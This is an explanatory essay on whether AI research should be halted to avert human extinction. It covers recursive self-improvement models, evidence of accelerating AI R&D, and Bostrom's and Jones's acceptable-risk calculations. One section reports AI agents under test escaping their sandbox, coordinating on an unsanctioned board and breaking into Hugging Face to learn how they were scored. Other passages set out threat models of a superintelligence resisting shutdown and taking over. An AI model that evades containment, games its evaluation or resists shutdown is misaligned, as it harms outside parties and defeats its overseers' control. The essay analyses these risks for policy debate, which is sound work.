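# Should AI research be halted to prevent human extinction, and could it be?

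## What is an intelligence explosion, and why might it end in human extinction?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI. The underlying process, in which each system helps build a more capable successor, is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Some researchers expect this process to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Some of them also expect superintelligence to escape human control and kill everyone, and that fear motivates many of the proposals to halt work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

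The British mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, proposed the idea in 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), he imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, and most of the later debate is about that condition.

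### How the loop works, and what could stall it

A few thousand people do frontier AI research today. They think of changes to the way a model learns, write the code, test the changes on small models, keep what works and then train the next large model. AI systems already do part of this work, and a company with one capable system can run many copies of it at once. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, estimates that this could add the equivalent of millions of researchers. The next model then arrives sooner and does a larger share of the work, which speeds up the development of the one after it. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, warns that every round leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it starts helping to build its successor.

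However, Good skipped a step when he wrote "unquestionably". An improving researcher makes faster progress only if its ability grows at least as fast as the difficulty of the remaining problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", framed this as a question of returns on reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

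Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into a condition that someone could in principle measure. They follow algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing a developer needs to reach a given capability, and they ask how strongly three things respond to one another:

- *a* is the percentage by which the flow of new algorithmic improvements rises when efficiency is already 1% higher. Past discoveries may help with new ones, or may have used up the easy ones.
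- *b* is the percentage by which that flow rises when AI systems are 1% more capable.
- *c* is the percentage by which capability rises when efficiency is 1% higher.

Acceleration sustains itself when *a* + *b* × *c* is greater than 1. The threshold is 1 because of what happens when efficiency doubles. If the flow of improvements also doubles, efficiency keeps growing at the same percentage rate. If the flow less than doubles, percentage growth falls with each round. If it more than doubles, percentage growth rises with each round, even without extra staff or chips. For example, with invented values of 0.4 for *a* and 0.8 for *c*, raising *b* from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the total from 0.8 to 1.12. A modest change in how useful AI is to researchers can therefore turn slowing progress into accelerating progress.

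In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, *a* on its own is well below 1, and steady progress has needed ever more researchers. Whether an explosion happens therefore depends almost entirely on what AI adds, and Cunningham and colleagues list reasons why that contribution could shrink just as it becomes large. Testing new ideas takes chips, some of the work may still need human judgement, and good data may run short. Some improvements are also limited. For example, if a piece of software already runs at half its possible efficiency, AI can double its speed only once. If training a model involves two costly processes and AI speeds up only one, the other soon accounts for almost all the cost, and what looked like an explosion stalls. However, better AI also earns revenue, which can buy more chips and counteract this slowdown.

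*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* reaches a similar condition using a "reproduction number", by analogy with epidemics. A small improvement grows as it passes from one generation of models to the next if this number is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1. In this model, a developer can cross into the self-amplifying regime before results show any acceleration, and progress can be very fast without being self-amplifying. Both possibilities matter for anyone who hopes to detect the danger in time to act.

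### The evidence up to December 2026

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, publishes an index of how much of its own AI research Claude leads, with people supervising only at a high level. GovAI reports that the figure rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August 2026. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason for some caution. The index also does not measure how much faster the models are improving.

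Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules, sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions for reaching it. Capabilities must be improving, or the company must expect them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. Anthropic judged in its August risk report that its models had not reached the threshold, and in September it still found no sustained twofold acceleration.

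That judgement did not last through the autumn. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate was "around twice", though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised its researchers. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and they attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with much uncertainty, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks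 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Then, on 10 November, Anthropic told American securities regulators that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as saying that it based its decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

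Cotra explains why a doubling in the speed of AI progress implies a much larger change inside the laboratory. Capability depends on computing power and on methods. If growth in computing power did not speed up, methods must have been improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Better methods in turn depend on researchers' labour and on experiments. If the two count equally, so that progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, then labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises the estimate to roughly ten times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at as much as twelve times, although METR treated those polls as very weak evidence. As easy ideas run out, AI's help may have to keep growing just to hold progress at its new speed, so a doubling today does not guarantee a doubling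 next year.

Outsiders cannot fully check these findings, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the gain, and growth in the comparison years may have been unusually slow. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the findings appeared as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and describes METR as having close ties to the industry it monitors. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment from the companies for its work, though they give it access and free use of their models. In the same article, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees that AI is speeding up the research but finds it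 "hard to say exactly how much".

A doubling of speed also need not lead to self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues, writing in September, calculated that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many test scores, to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared was 9%, and rising. That estimate is shaky because it rests on engineers' reported gains, and it predates METR's figures. METR's finding does not refute it, though, because METR measured a higher speed, whereas Cunningham and colleagues ask whether speed would keep rising with a fixed supply of people and chips. In the same month, Naam (2026) made the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His essay also predates METR's access to Anthropic's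 unreleased models, where much of the acceleration appears.

At most, the evidence shows that AI is now a large cause of AI progress at one leading company. Nobody outside the company can tell whether that progress is self-sustaining. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next twelve months but had little confidence in that finding, having changed its mind several times along the way. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause. Mowshowitz puts the odds of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

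### The Hugging Face break-in

Faster AI progress threatens human survival only if people lose control of the AI. In the best-documented loss of control so far, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working in isolation, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

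Nobody instructed the agents to do this, and their sandbox failed to contain them. This supports the claim that current training does not reliably keep capable systems within bounds. But the argument that AI might cause human extinction needs much more support. The agents pursued a narrow goal and showed no sign of seeking power for its own sake, and people contained them within days. Cotra considers METR's acceleration report much more significant for risk, presumably because developers can fix a sandbox more easily than they can make up for a shortage of time.

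### The argument for extinction

The fullest popular statement of the case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Their argument has five main premises.

1. Unless someone stops the work, a developer will eventually build superintelligence.
2. Developers grow modern AI more than they design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and no one knows how to put a chosen goal into those numbers or to read one out. A superintelligence grown in this way will end up wanting things that its makers did not intend.
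3. Almost any such wants are easier to satisfy with more resources and less interference. The system would therefore have reason to take the energy and matter that people live on, and to prevent them from switching it off or building a rival.
4. A superintelligence that came into conflict with humanity would win.
5. There is no second attempt. Safety methods that worked on weaker systems must work the first time on a system that is able to defeat its makers.

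They conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone dies. The second premise relies on an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for eating energy-rich food, but humans went on to invent calorie-free sweeteners. The argument does not assume an intelligence explosion and could hold without one. An explosion would make the first premise come true sooner and the fifth much harder to escape, since people would have months instead of decades to learn from weaker systems.

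Critics object to different parts of the argument. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the explosion itself. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that the hypothesis needs growth to accelerate over a very long stretch, while good ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks appear and physical resources run out. This is an objection to the fast version of the first premise. The conditions in Cunningham and colleagues make his worry precise, and one doubling at one company falls far short of the sustained acceleration he wants evidence for. Even if he is right, superintelligence could still arrive slowly, and the rest of the argument would still apply.

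Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, rejects the first premise for today's language models, which he calls "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He also rejects the third premise, arguing that the urge to dominate belongs to certain social animals and not to intelligence as such, and that engineers can build AI around objectives with guardrails. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the third premise requires only a goal and an obstacle, not an urge to dominate, and their argument seems stronger here. The main question is whether engineers can choose the objectives, which falls under the second premise.

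Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, doubts the first premise in the near term because he denies that these models have reached general intelligence. He also disagrees with the fourth premise. He doubts that a catastrophe would lead to extinction, because humans are numerous, scattered and resourceful. His near-term doubts have become harder to sustain now that AI has, as Rodriguez notes, helped to settle a mathematical problem that stood for 87 years, but his point about extinction does not depend on them.

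Other writers think the danger comes from people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the fourth premise, arguing that intelligence does not turn into power by itself. They say institutions decide what an AI system is allowed to access, and that restricting the technology to a few hands could create a dangerous concentration of power. Tom Davidson and colleagues, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), take superintelligence seriously but worry about the case in which the second premise is false because the AI does what its owners want, and those owners want to seize a country. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, says in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that letting AI control the development of its successors without real human oversight is a bad idea, and he supports laws against it.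 He regards that as a narrow risk, distinct from the ordinary use of AI to improve AI, and fears that alarm about it will lead governments to suppress the ordinary use.

### What the probability estimates are worth

People who accept some of the premises and doubt others often estimate the chance of extinction, and their estimates span nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. Soares has put it at 95% or more if the field continues as it is. Geoffrey Irving, who became chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute after working at OpenAI and DeepMind, gave about 50% in TIME in October 2026. Alex Turner, known for mathematical work on why goal-seeking systems tend to acquire power, puts it at one in three. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC in 2024 that the chance was 10 to 20% within thirty years. He has said that his own guess would be higher,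 but that he lowers it out of respect for colleagues who disagree.

Survey estimates are lower. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording, and between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. The researchers answered in late 2023, before most of the evidence described above existed, and only about one in seven of those invited took part. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median specialist in AI risk estimated a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with a proven record on shorter-range questions, estimated 0.38%. The two groups exchanged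 arguments for months but barely changed their estimates.

All of these estimates are personal judgements, because there are no past cases from which to calculate them and no accepted model that produces them. The people who gave them were also answering different questions. Some meant literal extinction while others included permanent loss of control, only some set a date, and Soares's figure assumes that nobody changes course. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, objects to treating the probability as fixed, arguing that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is correct as far as it goes, and it applies equally to a halt, which could also change the probability. The estimates show that many well-informed people, some of them inside the institutions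 closest to the technology, think the chance is far too large to ignore, but they cannot establish whether it is 2% or 50%.

### Slowdown, pause, moratorium, ban

Proposals to reduce the danger by holding back AI differ greatly in what they would require, but people often treat them as the same in public debate.

A *slowdown*, which its supporters call pacing, means deliberately developing AI more slowly. In late 2026, for example, Amodei offered that Anthropic would not use a model that advances the frontier for research on improving future models during the first 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares such measures to easing off the accelerator in thick fog near a precipice, and argues that the only sensible thing to do there is stop the car.

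The other proposals do stop it, and *halt* is the general word for them. A *pause* ends at a set time or when set conditions are met. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. A *moratorium* lasts until someone decides to resume. If nobody can agree on whether to resume, a pause with an end date still expires, while a moratorium stays in force. A *ban* is meant to be permanent, and its advocates usually want it to cover only superintelligence. A widely signed statement of October 2025 called for a "prohibition" on superintelligence, but the proposal is closer to a moratorium because it would lapse given broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

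This raises the separate questions of whether a halt to AI research is justified and whether it is feasible. The first depends on how likely extinction is, what people would lose from a halt, and which means of imposing one are permissible. The second depends on what governments would have to control, whether they could detect cheating, and whether enough of them would agree. Someone could think a halt is justified but impossible, or feasible but not worth the losses.

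## How high must the risk of extinction be before stopping is the better choice?

Two people can agree that AI has a 20% chance of causing human extinction and still disagree about whether to stop building it, because they count different losses. On a *person-affecting* view, only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone decides matter, so the loss from extinction is the rest of some eight billion people's lives. On an *impersonal* view, future lives that may or may not come to exist also have value, so the loss includes everyone who would have come later. In published models, the highest acceptable risk ranges from nearly zero to 97%, mostly because the modellers value different things. Their guesses about what AI could do are broadly similar.

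### Surgery for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) takes the person-affecting view and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone alive today will be dead within a century. If superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, a halt would lead to deaths that it could have prevented.

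His simplest calculation needs two numbers. The first is how long people have left without superintelligence. Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he rounds the difference to 40 years. The second is how long they would have with it. He supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07%. At a constant yearly risk, average remaining life is one divided by that risk, or about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability *x* and otherwise succeeds, it raises life expectancy when

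(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the cut-off would be 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, it would be 33%.

Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because it leaves out more exotic ways to extend life. But the calculation assumes that a successful launch delivers the medicine to everyone. If only one person in ten received it, average remaining life would be 176 years and the cut-off would fall to 77%. If one in a hundred did, the cut-off would be about 25%. The same figures apply if everyone received the medicine but it had only a one in ten, or one in a hundred, chance of working.

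Discounting matters even more. Many people care less about benefits the further off they are, and economists represent this with a yearly discount rate. At 3% a year, an expected 40 years of life is worth about 18 years today, while an expected 1,400 is worth only about 33, because most of those years are far away. This lowers the cut-off from 97% to 44%. People may also value the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth. As Bostrom notes, few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He represents this with a fairly mild curve from health economics, which on its own would lower the cut-off only to about 93%.

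### How long to wait

Developers can usually choose to launch later, rather than today or never. If safety research is reducing the risk, waiting might be better, just as a patient might do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon. Bostrom therefore assumes that the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year and asks when waiting stops being worthwhile.

Suppose that the risk today is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year brings it down to 18%, a gain of 2 percentage points. In that year each person also has about a 2.5% chance of dying of something else, and this matters in the 80% of cases in which the launch would have saved them, so the cost is also about 2 points. Gain and cost almost cancel, and the best delay is only eight months. From a starting risk of 50%, the first year of waiting gains 5 points and costs about 1.25, so it pays to wait much longer. In general,

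best delay = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the starting risk, *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. With a starting risk of 50% and an *r* of 0.105, which corresponds to a fall of 10% a year, the result is 9.4 years.

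The table gives the best delay for each of four starting risks. In each half, every row after the first adds one assumption to those of the row above it.

| Assumptions | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk falls 10% a year** | | | | |
| Only years of life count | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 17.4 years |
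| Life after launch twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 12.8 years |
| Extra years worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 14.1 years |
| **Risk falls 1% a year** | | | | |
| Only years of life count | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | none | 29.1 years | 75.8 years | 92.9 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | none | none | 27.1 years | 44.2 years |
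| Extra years worth less and less | 4 days | 4.4 years | 31.7 years | 46.3 years |

One entry differs from the paper. Bostrom's table lists 14.3 years for a 95% risk falling by 1% a year, but a reader recalculated it using the formula and got 31.4.

The speed of safety progress matters as much as the starting risk. If research halves the risk every year, the best delay is less than five years even if the risk starts at 95%. If research doesn't reduce the risk, waiting has no benefit, and the simplest version of the calculation favours launching immediately even at 95%, because a 5% chance of 1,400 years of life gives an expected 70 years, compared with 40 without a launch. The best delay is longest when the risk starts high and falls slowly.

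The best launch date is also far from safe. Under the assumptions of the fourth row, with the risk falling by 10% a year from 50% or more, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone is still about 21%. That figure is about 4% if the risk halves each year, and between 48% and 60% if it falls by 1% a year. A patient with a fatal illness might reasonably accept such odds, but someone who wants to wait until superintelligence is safe would need a longer halt.

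### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system, because they can then probe it and use it to help with the work. In his more detailed scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after the system is built, then 25% for a year, then 5% and finally 2%. In one scenario, where the system is five years away and the risk today is 50%, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once the system exists. If the decision-maker could also control the pace of development, it would be better still to build the system at once, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch it 3.7 years before it would otherwise have been built.

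This result depends heavily on the burst of progress at the end, which is assumed rather than measured. It also requires someone to be able to stop at exactly the right moment, although Bostrom observes that the front-runner's lead over its competitors is only a few months. If the burst is smaller than he expects, or nobody can pause when that moment comes, the case for hurrying towards it is much weaker.

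Bostrom also considers regular safety tests. With these, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. The tests he imagines can identify a terrible system but barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In one scenario, they reduce the average risk at launch only from 22.9% to 20.6%.

Better medicine would change the advice more. If it stopped people dying of old age without the help of superintelligence, far fewer would die during a delay. In a scenario with a 50% starting risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3, and to 14.9 with a lower discount rate. Bostrom concedes that such a breakthrough could make the best date considerably later, but he never estimates how likely it is. This omission matters because work on ageing is the obvious alternative for anyone who wants longer lives without the risk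 from superintelligence.

Not everyone has the same interest in waiting. The old and the sick may not live to see a later launch, and people whose lives are poor or miserable have less to lose. A policy that gives extra weight to the worse off would therefore favor an earlier launch. The opposite follows if a life is more or less complete at about seventy, since the young would then have the most to lose and the old little to gain. Bostrom rejects that idea as a reaction to the frailty that now comes with age. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

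### What the patient did not agree to

In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, Bostrom says that the 97% figure shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, and that calling such a risk acceptable could be highly misleading. The paper adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But he invited readers to take the figure as an acceptable risk by heading the table that contains it "Acceptable AI-risk".

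In the same discussion, Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that a surgical patient decides whether to have the operation, whereas in Bostrom's calculation a planner decides by adding up years of life. Kulveit also points out that a count of people's own years leaves out other things they want, such as happy lives for their children, the survival of the world and, for some, a world they understand. Bostrom replies that anyone can study the trade-offs without settling who should decide, and that concern for children and concern for ageing parents roughly cancel out. The first reply is fair, but setting aside who decides removes much of what made the surgery comparison persuasive. Unlike a patient who dies in a failed operation, the billions of people killed by a failed launch would not have consented to the risk, and many would have refused it.

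Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, attacks the person-affecting view itself. He argues that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything for very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He calls the view "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for public decisions. Bostrom replies that he does not consider it the correct view overall. He treats it as one member of a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories each have some say, and thinks it is useful to know what it implies.

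Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument for near-certain extinction appeared in the previous section, can share Bostrom's concern for people alive today and still reject his conclusion. In their view, a delay loses no lives if the superintelligence would kill the same people. The arithmetic largely supports them. The loss from a year of waiting is 2.5% multiplied by the chance that the launch would have gone well, or about an eighth of a percentage point at a 95% risk. Even very slow safety progress outweighs that loss. The disagreement is then mainly about how large the risk is and whether it will fall. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, but Bostrom notes that they also seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after genetic engineering has produced people clever enough to do it safely.

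### Faster growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks a similar question about wealth. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, about five times the long-run American rate, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. Society chooses how many years to use it. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up", since he is interested in how the answer changes with the assumptions.

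The cost of another year is the chance of extinction multiplied by the value of the lives at stake. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average yearly consumption of $40,000. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

risk per year × value of a year of life < growth per year

with the value of life measured in years of consumption. At the start, 1% × 6 is 6%, which is less than 10%, so society should use the AI. As people grow richer, however, they have more to lose and would pay more to stay alive. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

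How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and the value of life rises slowly. Society would run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction over that time. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss would already be 12% at the outset, and the right choice would be never to begin.

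Now suppose that each doubling of consumption adds only half as much welfare as the one before. Welfare then has a ceiling, and with Jones's numbers the average American already enjoys six-sevenths of the maximum. In this case society should run the AI for four and a half years, end up 57% richer and accept a 4% chance of extinction.

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when AI is adopted and allows AI to halve the death rate, which raises the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years. He also considers an economic "singularity" that makes everyone infinitely rich instantly. The table shows the highest risk worth taking in each case.

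| How quickly extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| Quickly (each doubling adds half as much) | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Very quickly (each doubling adds a quarter as much) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

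The first row implies that people should accept near-certain extinction for a small chance of limitless wealth. Jones finds this kind of result unappealing and notes that a large literature in economics uses the faster curves. On those curves, economic growth alone, however fast, does not justify a risk of more than a few per cent. Longer lives do, because the benefit and the risk are both measured in years of life, and the people who might die could also gain another century. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends almost entirely on medicine, as it does in Bostrom's paper, and supporters of rapid development who appeal to prosperity alone have a much weaker argument.

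In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones observes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its national income during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts believe that the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. If Americans value a life at about $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each of them, or two and a half years' consumption. It is less clear how much risk a given amount of spending would remove. Allowing for that uncertainty, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk can be justified even if future generations are given no weight. By that standard, a halt that costs a few per cent of income for several years is not excessive for a risk of a few per cent, provided that it works.

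### Counting people who might never live

On an impersonal view, the stakes are much larger. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered how many people could live if humanity settled the surrounding galaxies, and estimated that each second of delay forgoes many trillions of potential lives. He still concluded that reducing extinction risk matters more than speed, because extinction would lose the whole future and a delay only a small part of it. If the future could last a billion years, reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to ten million years, or 1% of that time. He acknowledged at the time that people who count only the living would care much more about speed.

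Humanity should still not wait forever, because nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end the future during a long halt. Waiting stops being worthwhile when another year adds less to the chance of a safe launch than those dangers take away. D. Binder reached a rule of this kind in a short 2021 model, which Bostrom summarises. Take the earlier example of a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, and suppose, for illustration, that other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction. On the person-affecting view, the best delay was eight months, and the remaining risk was about 19%. On the impersonal view, the best delay is about 29 years, and the remaining risk is about 1%. Both calculations make the same assumptions about AI, but the yearly danger of waiting changes from a 2.5% chance that a particular person dies to a 0.1% chance that humanity does.

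Reasoning on this scale faces three serious objections. The first is that people discount the future. At a rate of 1% a year, an endless future is worth about as much as the next hundred years, and one percentage point of risk is worth about one year of delay instead of ten million. But this rate has odd results over long periods, making a death a thousand years from now matter about 21,000 times less than a death today. It makes sense to discount money, because later generations may be richer, and to discount benefits that may never arrive. Discounting lives just because they come later is much harder to defend, and the economist Frank Ramsey called the practice "ethically indefensible" in 1928.

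David Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) raises a different problem. If humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction in every century, it will survive four more centuries on average. Removing all the danger from this century raises the average to five. If the chance is 10%, the average rises from nine to ten. The gain is one century either way, which is valuable but hardly astronomical. It becomes astronomical only if the danger is high now and very low afterwards. Some writers expect this, and call the present the "time of perils". One of their main reasons is that a well-designed superintelligence would protect humanity from other threats. The impersonal case for a halt is therefore strongest for people who think that superintelligence should eventually be built.

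Finally, when enough lives are at stake, almost any gamble can look worthwhile. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom took 10^16 future lives as a cautious estimate. Reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation, more than almost any other project could. Philosophers call a theory *fanatical* if it always prefers a tiny chance of a vast benefit to the certainty of a large one. Many see fanaticism as a sign of a mistake, but it is hard to avoid. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that a theory which rejects such gambles must either pass up arbitrarily large gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

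The charge of fanaticism is fair against anyone who would halt AI over a one in a billion chance of extinction. It is much weaker at the probabilities researchers give, which mostly range from under 1% to well over 10%. If the risk is 10% and a halt could halve it, the halt could prevent an expected 400 million deaths among people alive today, even without counting people who might live in the future.

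One of Jones's results is more awkward for the impersonal view. If AI does not lengthen lives, the highest risk worth taking falls towards zero as the discount rate does, as expected. If AI does lengthen lives, it rises instead, to as much as 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. The limit is this high partly because Jones assumes a fixed birth rate, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. With a fixed number of births, the limit is 50%. More importantly, his model only compares using AI with permanently doing without it. Jones accepts that it may be better to delay until the risk can fall no further and only then apply his cut-offs. Future generations would still get their longer lives after a delay, so his result counts against a permanent ban but not against waiting.

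### Between the two views

Few people hold either view strictly. Habryka suggests asking a politician how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived out their lives happily. He expects nearly every politician to call it a catastrophe, although on a strict person-affecting view nothing terrible has happened. Another participant in the discussion replies that people show little concern for posterity, since they have fewer children and keep burning fossil fuels. The same writer cites a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked in the plainest way did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. In the same research, however, many more did so when told that the future would otherwise go very well. People seem to care somewhat about the distant future, but less than a strict impersonal view requires.

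Even a little of that concern changes Bostrom's results. His simplest models, like Jones's, treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population, although Jones notes that many people feel the two are different. One commenter points out that, on Bostrom's first calculation, a launch with a 97% risk of extinction is no worse than one that is certain to kill 97% of humanity and gives the survivors 1,400 years each. Most people would find the second launch monstrous, even though it at least leaves survivors to carry on. Bostrom replies that there may be reasons to treat a deliberate lottery of death differently from allowing technology to advance, and that many people object to such unequal outcomes.

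The same commenter then reran the simplest timing model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay grows from eight months to eleven years. Expected remaining life drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to about 6%. Immediate launch is no longer the best choice in any of the cases in Bostrom's first timing table, and the best launch date moves back by at least four years in every case. But the sacrifice achieves nothing if safety research makes no progress during the delay.

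## Would a halt remove the danger or only postpone it?

A halt would postpone the danger, but the delay would not by itself reduce it. If developers stopped for five years, learned nothing and then resumed, people would have lived five more years, which is worth something, but they would then face the same danger. There might also be more chips and more competitors by then.

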